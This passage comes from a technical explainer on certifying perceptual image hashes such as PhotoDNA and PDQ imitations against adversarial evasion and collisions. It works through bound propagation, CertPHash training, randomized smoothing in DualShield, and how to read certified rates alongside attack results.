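where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Adding or scaling linear bounds gives more linear bounds, so the method can trace the output back to the pixels and then insert the worst permitted pixel values.

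The third case leaves some looseness. The table compares two calculations whose true result is always 0, with x between −1 and 1.

| Method | Range for x − x | Range for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −2 to 2 | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 or 1 | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds, slope ½ | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

CROWN chooses a slope of 0 or 1 for each ReLU. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes together by gradient descent, as *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) explains.

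Linear bounds are usually tighter than interval bounds, but they can be looser. In the example with weights 2, 3 and 4, a slope of 1 at both ReLUs gives a lower bound of −24, while intervals give the exact value of 0. Both bounds are valid, so a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one.

### From an output range to an evasion certificate

To certify an image, the verifier compares its hash with the range of hashes that permitted changes could produce. At each position, it takes the end of the range farther from the original value. It then adds up these differences:

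worst distance ≤ sum over all positions of max(uᵢ − hᵢ, hᵢ − lᵢ),

where hᵢ is the original value at position i, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of its range. Here is an example for a hash with three numbers.

| Position | Original value | Guaranteed range | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 to 13 | 3 |
| 2 | 40 | 38 to 41 | 2 |
| 3 | 25 | 20 to 27 | 5 |

The total is 10, so the image has a certificate at a match threshold of 12 but not at 8. It may still be safe at 8, because there may be no single perturbation that produces all three differences.

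Yang and colleagues' certificates apply to an exact copy of the reference plus a perturbation. A cropped copy's hash may already be some distance d from the reference hash before anyone attacks it. If a perturbation provably can't move the copy's hash by more than B, the copy is guaranteed to match when d + B is within the threshold. At a threshold of 1,800, a copy that starts 1,000 away needs a bound of 800 or less.

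The certificate also has to use the same distance as the platform. The CertPHash condition adds up differences between the network's outputs, which can be fractions. A platform that rounded those outputs to bits would need a proof for the rounded hash, because small changes in the outputs can flip many bits. For example, if all 256 outputs rise from 0.45 to 0.55, they move by 25.6 in total, well within a threshold of 90, but rounding flips all 256 bits.

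### Training a network to have tight bounds

Bounds for an ordinary network are often too wide to be useful, so Yang and colleagues build the bounds into training as their network learns to imitate an existing hash function. Training tries to minimise

evasion term + λ × collision term + μ × functionality term,

where λ and μ set the weight of the second and third terms.

The evasion term is an upper bound on the distance between the network's output for a perturbed image and the existing function's hash of the original. Reducing this bound trains the network to approximate the original's hash, whether or not the image is perturbed.

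The collision term uses a lower bound on the distance between the hashes of two different images after both are perturbed. If this bound is below the match threshold, the penalty is the difference between them. With a threshold of 1,800, a lower bound of 1,500 adds a penalty of 300, and a lower bound of 1,900 adds none. Without this term, the network could satisfy the evasion term too easily by giving many images similar hashes.

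The functionality term keeps the bounds stable early in training. It penalises intervals that grow too wide and layers in which positive and negative ReLU inputs are badly out of balance. Its weight falls to zero during a warm-up, while the permitted perturbation grows from zero to its target. On the COCO photographs, the warm-up lasts 80 of the 160 passes through the training images.

The training instructions that Yang and colleagues released use CROWN-IBP for COCO. This method, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), combines fast interval bounds with the tighter bounds of CROWN.

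Tests with different weights suggest that the collision and functionality terms both matter. With no collision term, many unrelated images matched. Setting λ to 0.1 or more reduced these errors, but at 10 the network recognised slightly fewer altered copies. Raising μ from zero to 0.5 increased the recognition rate by 20% for cropped copies and by 50% for horizontally flipped copies.

### Why adversarial training leaves the bounds loose

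For comparison, Yang and colleagues used adversarial training for a network called AdvPHash. They kept the same evasion and collision terms, but calculated them from perturbations found by an attack instead of from guaranteed bounds. This teaches the network to resist the perturbations that the attack finds, but doesn't directly reduce the upper bound on what any perturbation could do to the hash.

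Large weights that cancel each other out, as in x − x, widen the intervals without affecting the network's real output. Attacks can't exploit these weights, so adversarial training doesn't penalise them, but training on the bounds does. Gowal and colleagues found that interval bounds can be very loose for an ordinary network but become tight when the network is trained on them.

Comparing the two kinds of network using only bound propagation is therefore one-sided. Gowal and colleagues note that training on one kind of bound can make a network easy to verify only with that kind. They therefore used an exact solver to compare their classifiers, which can give a definite answer but may take a very long time. They allowed ten minutes per image, tried a faster approximate method if the solver ran out of time, and counted the image as unsafe if that failed too.

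The CertPHash comparison doesn't include an exact check of this kind. A low certified rate for AdvPHash therefore shows that the verifier could prove little about it, and the true share of safe images may be much higher.

### Evasion certificates on photographs

The main results are for a network trained to imitate PhotoDNA. The test set contained 10,000 COCO photographs at 64×64 pixels, and the match threshold was 1,800. The table shows the certified no-evasion rate, and its second column lists the largest perturbation used in training. BasePHash was trained only to imitate PhotoDNA.

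| Network | Training limit | Certified at 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasePHash | None | 97.40% | 57.28% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvPHash | 8/255 | 99.96% | 97.44% | 40.66% | 0.01% |
| CertPHash | 1/255 | 100% | 100% | 93.93% | 79.51% |
| CertPHash | 2/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.14% |
| CertPHash | 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the verifier certified all 10,000 photographs for the CertPHash network trained at that limit, but only one for AdvPHash. It certified 7,951 for the CertPHash network trained at 1/255, even though the limit was eight times the one used in training. For the other 2,049, the result doesn't show whether evasion is possible.

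Each certificate is a proof about one photograph, but the 100% rate is also good evidence about new photographs from the same source. The binomial bound puts the share of these without a certificate at no more than 0.03%, with 95% confidence. A platform could avoid relying on that estimate by running the verifier on each of its own references.

The results were similar in a test closer to content moderation. On 6,000 sexually explicit images, CertPHash trained at 1/255 had certificates for 98.25% at 8/255, and the version trained at 8/255 had them for all 6,000. Both networks had trained on other images from the same collection, so the test doesn't show what share of images from other sources would get certificates.

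When trained for L2 perturbations with a limit of 0.15, CertPHash had certificates for every COCO photograph at an L2 norm of 0.2, while AdvPHash had none. The L2 and L-infinity certificates cover different changes. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value in a 64×64 image by eight levels, which gives an L2 norm of about 3.5. An L2 limit of 0.2 rules that out but allows a change of 51 levels to a single value, which the L-infinity limit forbids.

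The certified rate can also fall when the images and threshold change. Sun and colleagues ran the CertPHash verifier on 300 pairs of photographs and generated images, with a threshold of 20% of bits. At an L2 norm of 0.1, it certified 99.7% of pairs for the PhotoDNA imitation and 90.7% for the PDQ imitation. At 0.2, it certified 98.3% for the PhotoDNA imitation and none for the PDQ imitation.

### Why 100% certified can still mean a poor hash

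A certified no-evasion rate measures only whether the hash stays stable, so a hash that gave every image the same code would score 100%, however large the perturbation. A classifier's certified accuracy also depends on whether its answers are correct. Gowal and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of the same size and could certify only 6.13% of them as correctly classified at 1/255. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score about 0.1% on their test, because it would be wrong about almost every image.

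In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues found signs of this problem in the PDQ imitation when they measured per-bit entropy on 1,000 COCO photographs. A bit has an entropy of 1 if it equals 1 for exactly half the images, and 0 if it is the same for all of them.

| Hash | Average entropy per bit | Highest possible average distance between two photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1.00 | 128 bits |
| CertPHash imitation of PDQ, trained at 2/255 | 0.50 | 64 bits |
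| CertPHash imitation of PDQ, trained at 8/255 | 0.43 | 55 bits |

The last column follows from the entropy. If a bit equals 1 for a share p of images, two randomly chosen images differ at that bit with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most half the bit's entropy. For both imitations, the average distance between unrelated photographs is therefore well below the match threshold of 90 that Yang and colleagues use for PDQ. An evasion certificate at that threshold would provide little assurance on these photographs, because a typical unrelated image would match too.

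Jiang and colleagues propose a rival defence, and one of them also led the DualShield study. The entropy result and the collisions found in that study therefore don't come from fully independent groups. The entropy figures also don't apply to the PhotoDNA imitation used for the COCO results.

### Certifying against collisions

Collision certification works backward from hashes to images. The preimage of a set of hashes is the set of all inputs that produce one of them. For each registered image, the verifier calculates a region that contains the whole preimage of the hashes within the match threshold. If the regions for two images don't overlap, no input can match both.

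For example, the network with weights 2, 3 and 4 multiplies any positive input by 24 and gives 0 for any other input. Suppose reference A has an input of 0.5 and a hash of 12, and reference B has an input of 1.5 and a hash of 36.

| Match threshold | Inputs that match A | Inputs that match B | Can one input match both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.25 to 1.75 | No |
| 15 | −1 to 1.125 | 0.875 to 2 | Yes, from 0.875 to 1.125 |

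At a threshold of 15, A and B still don't match each other, because their hashes differ by 24. But an input of 1 has a hash of 24 and matches both.

Even when the regions for A and B are separate, an attacker may be able to alter B until it matches A, because the altered image may no longer match B. An evasion certificate for B rules this out for permitted changes by guaranteeing that the changed image still matches B. Since no image can match both, the changed image can't match A.

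Preimages have complicated shapes, so the verifier encloses each one in a simpler, larger region. If these regions are too large, they can overlap even when the true preimages don't. Yang and colleagues use INVPROP, a method from *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023). On a small control problem, INVPROP's regions were 1.46 times the size of the true preimages, compared with 4,021 times for an earlier method.

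### What the 95.41% figure covers

CertPHash's certified no-collision rate of 95.41% comes from a much easier setting than the COCO results, with MNIST digits and a four-layer network. The verifier only looked for overlaps between images in the test set, so the rate doesn't cover an unrelated picture uploaded later unless that picture is added to the comparison.

Yang and colleagues also restricted the search to inputs within 96 grey levels of each test image at every pixel, to keep the regions tight. This restriction leaves a serious gap. Suppose digit A is black at a pixel where digit B is white. A copy of B with changes of up to eight levels still differs from A by at least 247 levels at that pixel, so the search for inputs that match A excludes the copy even if it does match.

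The restriction could also separate digits regardless of what the network computes. At the pixel where A is black and B is white, the search covers levels 0 to 96 for A and 159 to 255 for B, so the two ranges can't overlap. Most pairs of digits probably have such a pixel, which would make a high no-collision rate easy to reach. However, BasePHash and AdvPHash both scored 0%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to loose bounds. Loose bounds alone couldn't make two ranges overlap if the restriction had already separated them, so the restriction may matter less than the pixel example suggests. An evaluator could check this by counting how many of the input ranges overlap.

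The paper is also unclear about whether the rate counts images or pairs. The remaining 4.59% would be 459 of the 10,000 images, or up to about 2.3 million of the 50 million possible pairs.

The introduction to the CertPHash paper gives 100% certified no-evasion and 95% no-collision at 8/255 in one sentence, but no single network in the paper has both results.

| | Evasion result | Collision result |
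|---|---|---|
| Images | COCO photographs, 64×64, colour | MNIST digits, 28×28, greyscale |
| Network | ResNet with 3 million parameters | Four-layer network |
| Hash imitated | PhotoDNA | PDQ |
| Certified rate | 100% | 95.41% |

The MNIST network trained at 8/255 had a certified no-evasion rate of 99.90% at that size, so this is the figure to quote alongside 95.41%. The COCO network has no certified no-collision rate.

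Yang and colleagues say that their verifier couldn't handle larger networks in the collision test. This difficulty is partly fundamental. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) point out that computing preimage bounds is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, which no known method does efficiently in every case. They use random sampling instead and accept a small, bounded error. In collision certification, that error could leave out the inputs that cause a collision.

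INVPROP has handled networks with up to 8,112 input values, about ten times as many as an MNIST digit has. A 64×64 colour photograph has 12,288, so the number of pixels may not be the main obstacle. The network's depth and the looseness of its bounds also matter.

### From the certified network to a real platform

All the CertPHash certificates are for images of 64×64 pixels or smaller, but some can extend to larger uploads. If a platform shrinks images by averaging blocks of pixels, changing each value in the upload by at most eight levels changes each value in the small image by at most eight levels. Ignoring rounding, the L-infinity certificate then covers the upload as well. Some other shrinking methods give certain pixels negative weights, which can enlarge a perturbation, so an evaluator has to check which method the platform uses.

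The platform would also have to adopt a new network and rehash all its references. Training CertPHash on COCO took about six hours on one high-end graphics processor, compared with just over one hour for BasePHash. Once trained, CertPHash takes no more computation to run than an ordinary network of the same size. Yang and colleagues also measured training times for networks with 20 million and 100 million parameters, but don't report certificates for them.

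The most important limit for existing platforms is that a certificate for an imitation of PhotoDNA or PDQ doesn't cover the original. To apply it to the original, an evaluator would need to know how far the two functions' hashes can differ on the reference image and on every version of it that the permitted changes can produce. Comparing the functions on test images can't establish that, just as a failed attack can't establish robustness, because neither checks every such version.

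It may be possible to prove a bound for PDQ directly. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, PDQ shrinks the image, calculates 256 weighted sums of its pixels, and writes a 1 for each sum at or above the median. The squared weights in each sum add up to 1, so a perturbation of the shrunken image with an L2 norm of ε can move each sum, and the median, by at most ε. Only bits whose sums lie within 2ε of the median can flip. If at most 31 bits are that close, the perturbed image still matches the original at the threshold in PDQ's documentation.

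This proof needs no neural network, but it would probably cover only very small perturbations, because most of PDQ's sums lie close to the median, as Jiang and colleagues found. Their method spreads the values more evenly so that fewer bits are easy to flip. They tested it only with attacks and ordinary edits, and say they are working on certificates for it.

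## Certifying a hash by voting over noisy copies

Bound propagation needs a network's weights, and it works best on networks trained to have tight bounds. Randomized smoothing can certify a match decision without access to the hash's internals. The platform adds random noise to the images many times, runs its existing matcher on each noisy version and takes the majority decision. However, the platform has to change how it decides matches, and each certificate takes thousands of comparisons and has a small chance of being wrong.

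### From one comparison to a vote

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to build a smoothed version of any classifier. The smoothed version returns the answer that the original gives most often when Gaussian noise shifts every pixel value. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, sets the typical size of the shifts.

A matcher is a classifier with two answers, match and non-match. Sun and colleagues therefore apply the method to a reference and a query together:

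1. Add independent Gaussian noise to every colour value of both images, and clip any value that falls outside the valid range.
2. Hash the two noisy images with the existing function and compare their distance with the match threshold.
3. Do this 100 times with fresh noise and take the more common decision.
4. To certify that decision, do it another 5,000 times and count how often the same decision comes up.

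The second batch is separate because a lucky run of votes could otherwise both pick the winner and exaggerate its lead.

DualShield adds noise with a σ of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 grey levels. Over a 512×512 colour image, this noise has an L2 norm of about 89, roughly 300 times that of the largest perturbation DualShield certifies. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes drown out the small deliberate one.

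The proof holds for any hash, so a platform could in principle use this method to certify match decisions made with PDQ or PhotoDNA, not just with networks that imitate them. Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

### Deriving the certified radius

Let p be the probability that a noisy comparison gives a match. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator uses the votes to find a lower bound on it, p_low. The certified radius is

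R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_low),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.841 becomes 1 and 0.977 becomes 2. If at least 97.7% of noisy comparisons give a match and σ is 0.10, the radius is 0.20. If p_low is 0.5 or less, there is no certificate.

The formula comes from bounding how much a perturbation of size s can change the vote. The noisy copies of a query form a cloud around it. A perturbation moves the centre of the cloud, but the attacker can't choose the noise. The old and new clouds differ only along the direction of the move, where their centres are s/σ standard deviations apart. If s is small compared with σ, the clouds mostly overlap, so most noisy copies are almost as likely to appear after the attack as before it.

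The attacker would do best if the matcher failed on exactly those noisy copies that the move makes more common, which are the ones farthest along its direction. In the worst case, then, a flat boundary at right angles to the move separates the noisy copies that match from those that don't. Before the attack, this boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. The attack brings the centre s/σ standard deviations closer, so the share of matching votes can fall to

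Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ),

but no lower. This share stays above one half as long as s is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

No attack within the radius can do more damage than the bound allows, because the bound is calculated for the worst matcher that could have produced the votes and the worst perturbation against that matcher. The proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about how well any test can tell two distributions apart.

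Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote share alone can't guarantee a radius larger than R. For any perturbation beyond R, there is a matcher with the same vote share whose majority decision would change. A particular hash may still resist much larger perturbations. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose smoothed decision never changes, although the formula gives it a radius close to zero.

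The one-bit hash described earlier has the flat boundary of the worst case, and its reference is a distance of 1 from that boundary. With a σ of 0.10 and noise on the query only, that is ten standard deviations, so the formula gives a radius of 0.10 × 10 = 1. This radius is correct, since a change just over 1 flips the bit. But voting hasn't made this hash any harder to evade. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves the decisions of any such linear classifier unchanged. Voting can strengthen a hash with an irregular boundary, where a small pocket of non-matches near the image may change the result of one comparison but not the majority.

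### Two certificates with DualShield's settings

Sun and colleagues allow an error probability of 0.001 for each pair and calculate p_low with the Clopper-Pearson bound. If 4,600 of the 5,000 noisy comparisons match, the observed share is 0.92 and p_low is about 0.907. Since Φ⁻¹(0.907) is about 1.32, the certified radius is 0.10 × 1.32, or about 0.13.

Now suppose all 5,000 give a match. The true probability could still be slightly below 1, because a matcher that fails on one noisy copy in 10,000 would often pass this test. With n unanimous votes and an error probability of α, the bound is

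p_low = α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/5000) ≈ 0.99862.

This gives a radius of 0.10 × 2.993 = 0.2993. The table shows how far a perturbation could reduce the share of matching votes in each case.

| L2 norm of the perturbation | Lowest possible share after 4,600 matching votes | After 5,000 matching votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 79.5% | 99.4% |
| 0.10 | 62.8% | 97.7% |
| 0.13 | 51.0% | 95.5% |
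| 0.20 | 25.0% | 84.0% |
| 0.30 | 4.7% | 49.7% |

Both radii are tiny for a 512×512 picture. Even 0.2993 averages less than a tenth of a grey level per value.

### Why so many hashes score exactly 0.2993

A unanimous vote gives a pair the largest radius that these settings can certify, 0.2993. With full DualShield, seven of the eight hashes have a mean radius equal to this maximum, and NeuralHash has a mean of 0.2987.

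One dissenting vote in 5,000 would lower a pair's radius to about 0.290. For the mean over 300 pairs to round to 0.2993, at most two of that hash's 1.5 million votes can have dissented. The seven hashes may differ greatly in the size of perturbation they can really withstand, but the test stops before those differences appear. C-PDQ, which matched every unrelated pair in the collision test, has the same score as the other six.

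The one-bit hash would also be limited to 0.2993 with these settings, although its true radius is 1. More samples help very slowly.

| Noisy comparisons, all matching | Lower bound on the probability of a match | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.150 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.246 |
| 5,000 | 0.99862 | 0.299 |
| 50,000 | 0.99986 | 0.364 |
| 500,000 | 0.999986 | 0.419 |

Using ten times as many samples as DualShield would raise the ceiling only to about 0.36. Raising it to 0.6 would take about seven billion samples.

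Stronger noise raises the maximum certifiable radius without requiring more votes. Doubling σ to 0.20 could let the same 5,000 votes certify a radius of almost 0.6, provided that the hash still recognises the noisier images. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off for classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they raised σ from 0.5 to 1.0, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 57% to 44%, but they could certify 12% of images as correctly classified at an L2 radius of 3.0, compared with none at the lower σ.

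They also trained each classifier on noisy images, which DualShield doesn't do because it leaves the hash unchanged. An evaluator could compare hashes by repeating the certification at several noise levels, since a hash that tolerates only weak noise would fall below the ceiling as the noise increased.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) shows that part of the ceiling comes from the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is more cautious than necessary when almost all votes agree. Voráček proposes a randomized version that keeps the same error probability and gives slightly larger radii, which would raise the ceiling but not remove it.

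### Altering the reference before publication

The vote is weakest for copies close to the match threshold, which is 19 bits for NeuralHash in these tests. If a copy is 18 bits from its reference, noise that flips two more bits turns a match into a non-match.

Publication-time hardening alters the reference image before its release to try to move such copies away from the threshold. The platform runs a 200-step search for a small change to the image. The search favours changes that make noisy near-copies match more reliably, including copies altered by a short built-in attack. It penalises changes that distort the image or make unrelated images match. The search aims for a four-bit margin on the correct side of the threshold, so a NeuralHash copy should end up at most 15 bits from its reference.

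The platform then publishes the altered picture and registers it as the reference. Hardening alone provides no guarantee, so the certificate still comes from the vote, which uses the unchanged hash and the hardened reference.

| Hash | Mean radius, voting only | Certified at 0.1, voting only | Certified at 0.2, voting only | Mean radius, full DualShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 0.1685 | 63.7% | 51.3% | 0.2987 |
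| DINOHash | 0.2688 | 93.3% | 88.7% | 0.2993 |
| HybridHash | 0.2773 | 97.7% | 92.7% | 0.2993 |
| SSCD | 0.2151 | 75.3% | 69.0% | 0.2993 |
| SimDINO | 0.2182 | 78.3% | 69.0% | 0.2993 |
| ViT2Hash | 0.2655 | 92.7% | 86.3% | 0.2993 |
| C-PDNA | 0.2993 | 100% | 100% | 0.2993 |
| C-PDQ | 0.2993 | 100% | 100% | 0.2993 |
| Average | 0.252 | 87.6% | 82.1% | 0.299 |

The middle columns give the certified no-evasion rate over 300 pairs. With full DualShield, this rate is 100% at 0.2 for every hash.

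On average, hardening raised the mean radius from 0.252 to 0.299. The true improvement may be larger, because nearly every hardened pair reached the ceiling. The effect was also uneven. Hardening added 0.13 to NeuralHash's mean radius but couldn't add anything for the two CertPHash networks, C-PDNA and C-PDQ, which were already at the ceiling.

Hardening appears to change the picture perceptibly for most hashes, although Sun and colleagues describe the change as imperceptible. In their measurements, the average SSIM score between the original and hardened images is 0.99 for C-PDQ and 0.92 for C-PDNA, but between 0.63 and 0.74 for the other six. Unprotected images scored about 0.62 after white-box attacks with an L2 budget of 40, so hardening for ViT2Hash, at 0.63, distorts a picture about as much as the smallest of those attacks. Sun and colleagues acknowledge visible texture differences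 for some hashes and note that weaker hardening would reduce these differences but improve robustness less.

Only someone who controls an image's publication can harden it, so only the voting-only columns apply to images already in circulation. With voting alone, almost half of the NeuralHash test pairs have no certificate at an L2 norm of 0.2.

The same problem arises if someone keeps the original of a picture that the platform later hardens. The original can differ from the registered reference by up to about 56 in L2 norm, far outside a radius of 0.3. A certificate for the hardened copy therefore doesn't cover the original, which would need its own vote and certificate.

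### What the guarantee covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed matcher, so a platform that runs the hash once per query gets no protection from it, even with the same hash, reference and threshold. The DualShield radii for C-PDNA and C-PDQ therefore aren't directly comparable with the average radii of 0.2968 and 0.1282 that bound propagation gives for the same networks. Bound propagation certifies a single comparison without noise, and its certificates have no error probability.

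Each certificate covers only changes to one query, not to the registered reference. A cropped copy is a different query, usually far outside the radius around the original, and may fail to match the reference at all. SSCD has a mean radius of 0.2993 with full DualShield, but it misses 79.3% of mildly cropped copies.

The formula works for non-matches too. If an unrelated pair gets a large majority for "non-match", no change to the query within the radius can force a match, so the procedure could certify resistance to forced collisions by small perturbations. Sun and colleagues report radii only for pairs that should match.

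A more technical condition concerns the size of the vote. The proof is about the majority over all possible noise, whereas a platform has to decide from a limited number of noisy copies. Near the edge of the radius, the true share of matching votes may be only just above one half, and a small vote can then go the wrong way. Take a pair with 5,000 unanimous votes, and suppose that the hash is as bad as the proof allows. A fresh vote of 100 would then fail to give a majority for a match with these probabilities:

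| L2 norm of the perturbation | Chance of no majority for a match |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.28 | About 7% |
| 0.29 | About 26% |

Cohen and colleagues let the smoothed classifier abstain unless one answer has a clear lead. For a match decision with 100 votes and an error probability of 0.001, a clear lead means at least 67 votes. They warn that an attacker can force abstentions with a perturbation slightly smaller than the radius. The platform therefore has to decide how to handle abstentions. If it lets the image through, the attacker has evaded detection without breaking the certificate. Sending these images to a human reviewer would avoid this but would let attackers create work for the reviewers.

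The error probability of 0.001 applies to each pair separately. A platform that certified a million pairs should therefore expect up to 1,000 invalid certificates, which state a radius larger than the true one. The difference may be small, so an invalid certificate doesn't necessarily mean the match is easy to evade.

A platform that wants 99.9% confidence that all million certificates are valid can divide the error probability allowed for each one by a million. This reduces the radius for a unanimous vote only from 0.2993 to about 0.264.

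Claiming a smaller radius also makes errors much rarer. If the true radius were below 0.2, the chance of 5,000 unanimous votes would be about 1 in 10⁵⁰, so a platform can treat a claimed radius of 0.2 as practically certain for unanimous pairs.

### The cost of searching a large database

DualShield makes 5,100 noisy comparisons for each certified pair, 100 to choose the decision and 5,000 to certify it. Each comparison adds fresh noise to both images, so a certified pair takes 10,200 hash calculations. An ordinary query takes one if the reference hash is already stored.

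Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds on a single graphics card to certify one ImageNet photograph with about 100,000 noisy copies, or about 1.1 milliseconds per copy. The table uses that speed to estimate DualShield's running time. Hash networks and newer hardware may be several times faster or slower, so only the order of magnitude of each estimate is meaningful.

| Task | Hash calculations | Time on one card |
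|---|---|---|
| Decide one pair by a vote of 100 | 200 | 0.2 seconds |
| Decide and certify one pair | 10,200 | 11 seconds |
| Decide one upload against a million references | 200 million | 2.5 days |
| Decide and certify one upload against a million references | 10.2 billion | 130 days |

A platform can certify an exact copy of each reference once, when it registers the image, and use only the smaller vote for uploads. But even the smaller vote is too slow if every upload needs a separate vote against every reference.

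The guarantee would no longer hold if the platform took the shortcut of running the ordinary hash once to shortlist similar references, then voting only on those. The single comparison that produces the shortlist has no certificate, so an attacker could avoid the vote by keeping the right reference off the shortlist. The platform would have to prove that no permitted change can do this, perhaps with a much looser threshold and bound propagation.

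Adding noise only to the query is more promising. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies directly to this version, with the same formula for the radius. The platform would hash 100 noisy copies of each upload and compare them with the stored hashes. A larger database would require more comparisons between short codes, which are quick, but no more hash calculations.

Adding noise to the query alone would also remove an obstacle for platforms that hold only hashes of known illegal images, because DualShield needs the reference image in order to add noise to it. Sun and colleagues report no results for this version, so the radii and miss rates would have to be measured again.

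*RetrievalGuard* (2022) uses Gaussian noise to smooth the model that turns each image into a list of numbers, and certifies the result of a nearest-neighbour search instead of each pair's match decision. A platform could prepare the smoothed references in advance. However, certifying which reference is nearest doesn't establish that the query is within a match threshold of it.

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that using 10 or 100 times fewer samples commonly reduced the radius by only about 20%. Similarly, cutting DualShield's samples from 5,000 to 1,000 would lower its ceiling by 18%, from 0.299 to 0.246.

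The saving is larger if the platform needs to certify only a particular radius. With a σ of 0.10 and an error probability of 0.001, 301 unanimous votes are enough to certify a radius of 0.2, and 40 are enough for 0.1. The platform has to fix the number of votes in advance, because stopping once the count looks good would raise the error probability. Voráček's confidence sequences avoid this restriction by giving bounds that remain valid after every vote, so the evaluator can stop early on clear cases and continue on close ones.

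*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the result of the vote from the clean image. On image classifiers, one run of this network replaced up to 10,000 noisy evaluations, and the share of images certified as correctly classified stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the share with full sampling. The computation saved made up for the initial computation after about 100,000 queries.

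They haven't tested the method on hashes, and its error probability assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images. That may be reasonable when a platform certifies its own references, but not when it certifies uploads from attackers, who can look for images on which the second network overestimates the vote.

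## Reading certificates and attack results together

A certified rate can understate how robust a hash is, while the share of images that survive an attack can overstate it. Together, the two figures give an evaluator lower and upper bounds on the true value, provided they are measured on the same images.

### A floor and a ceiling

Take one set of permitted changes, such as every perturbation with an L-infinity norm of up to 8/255. The robust share is the share of test images for which no change in that set breaks the match. It follows that

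certified share ≤ robust share ≤ share that survives the attack.

The share of images that are robust is at least the certified share, because each certificate proves that an image is robust, and at most the share that survives attack, because each successful attack proves that an image isn't. If a verifier certifies 70% of images and an attack breaks 10%, the robust share lies between 70% and 90%. The remaining 20% of images have neither a certificate nor a known evasion.

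Both figures have to come from the same images, matcher and match threshold. If the perturbation sizes differ, the certificate's floor carries over only to smaller sizes and the attack's ceiling only to larger ones. A certificate for changes of up to eight grey levels also covers changes of up to four, but not up to 12. An attacker who can evade a match within an L2 budget of 40 can also do so within a budget of 90, but perhaps not within 20.

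In the eight-bit example, the proof covered changes of up to 11 levels per square, and the smallest successful change found had a size of 13. The breaking point is therefore above 11 and no higher than 13.

If an attack succeeds inside a certified set, at least one of the results is wrong. Evaluators should therefore also check the verification software by running their attacks at the certified size, where every attempt should fail.

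### Evasion attacks on the CertPHash networks

The table gives the results of the L2 attacks by Yang and colleagues on MNIST digits, with a match threshold of 90.

| Network | Training limit | Certified at 8/255 | Survived the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BasePHash | None | 0% | 0.88% |
| AdvPHash | 8/255 | 0% | 80.40% |
| CertPHash | 1/255 | 0% | 98.31% |
| CertPHash | 2/255 | 0% | 100% |
| CertPHash | 8/255 | 99.90% | 100% |

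The attack could make much larger changes than the certificate covers. Changing every pixel of a 28×28 digit by eight levels gives an L2 norm of 0.88, while the attack used norms of about 2.3. The attacker could therefore use every perturbation within 8/255 and many larger ones.

For AdvPHash, the adversarially trained network, the verifier certified no digits at 8/255. Yet 80.4% of digits survived the attack, whose largest pixel change averaged about 28 levels, over three times the size the verifier tested. Either the verifier's bounds are too loose to certify images that are safe, or the attack is too weak to find perturbations that exist. The two figures fit both explanations, and they don't narrow the range for the share of digits that are robust at 8/255, because the attack's survival rate is an upper limit only for the larger set of perturbations it searched.

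Loose bounds are the more likely explanation because AdvPHash's certified rate also fell from 99.83% at 2/255 to 0.18% at 4/255. It would be surprising if almost every digit became unsafe between those two sizes while four-fifths survived a much larger attack. An evaluator could test this on a sample of digits with an exact solver, or with a stronger attack restricted to 8/255.

The CertPHash networks in the last two rows, trained at 2/255 and 8/255, both survived every attack, so the attack results don't distinguish them. They may be equally robust, but only the network trained at 8/255 has a guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried.

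On COCO photographs, the two kinds of result lie much closer together.

| Network | Training limit | Certified at 8/255 | Survived an L2 attack of about 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BasePHash | None | 0% | 10.76% |
| AdvPHash | 8/255 | 0.01% | 31.20% |
| CertPHash | 1/255 | 79.51% | 45.43% |
| CertPHash | 8/255 | 100% | 98.99% |

For the network trained at 8/255, the certified floor at that size is 100%, so no attack result can change the conclusion about those photographs. The attack evaded 1.01% of matches with slightly larger perturbations, whose largest change averaged 8.9 levels. No verifier could therefore certify every photograph at much more than eight levels. The other 99% may withstand much larger changes.

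In the row for the network trained at 1/255, the verifier certified more photographs than survived the attack. The two figures are consistent because an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of at most 3.48 on these images. A perturbation with a norm of 3.7 must change at least one value by more than eight levels, so the certificate doesn't cover it. If both tests used the same photographs, at least 34% of them are safe at 8/255 but fail just beyond it.

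### A certified collision rate that an attack calls into question

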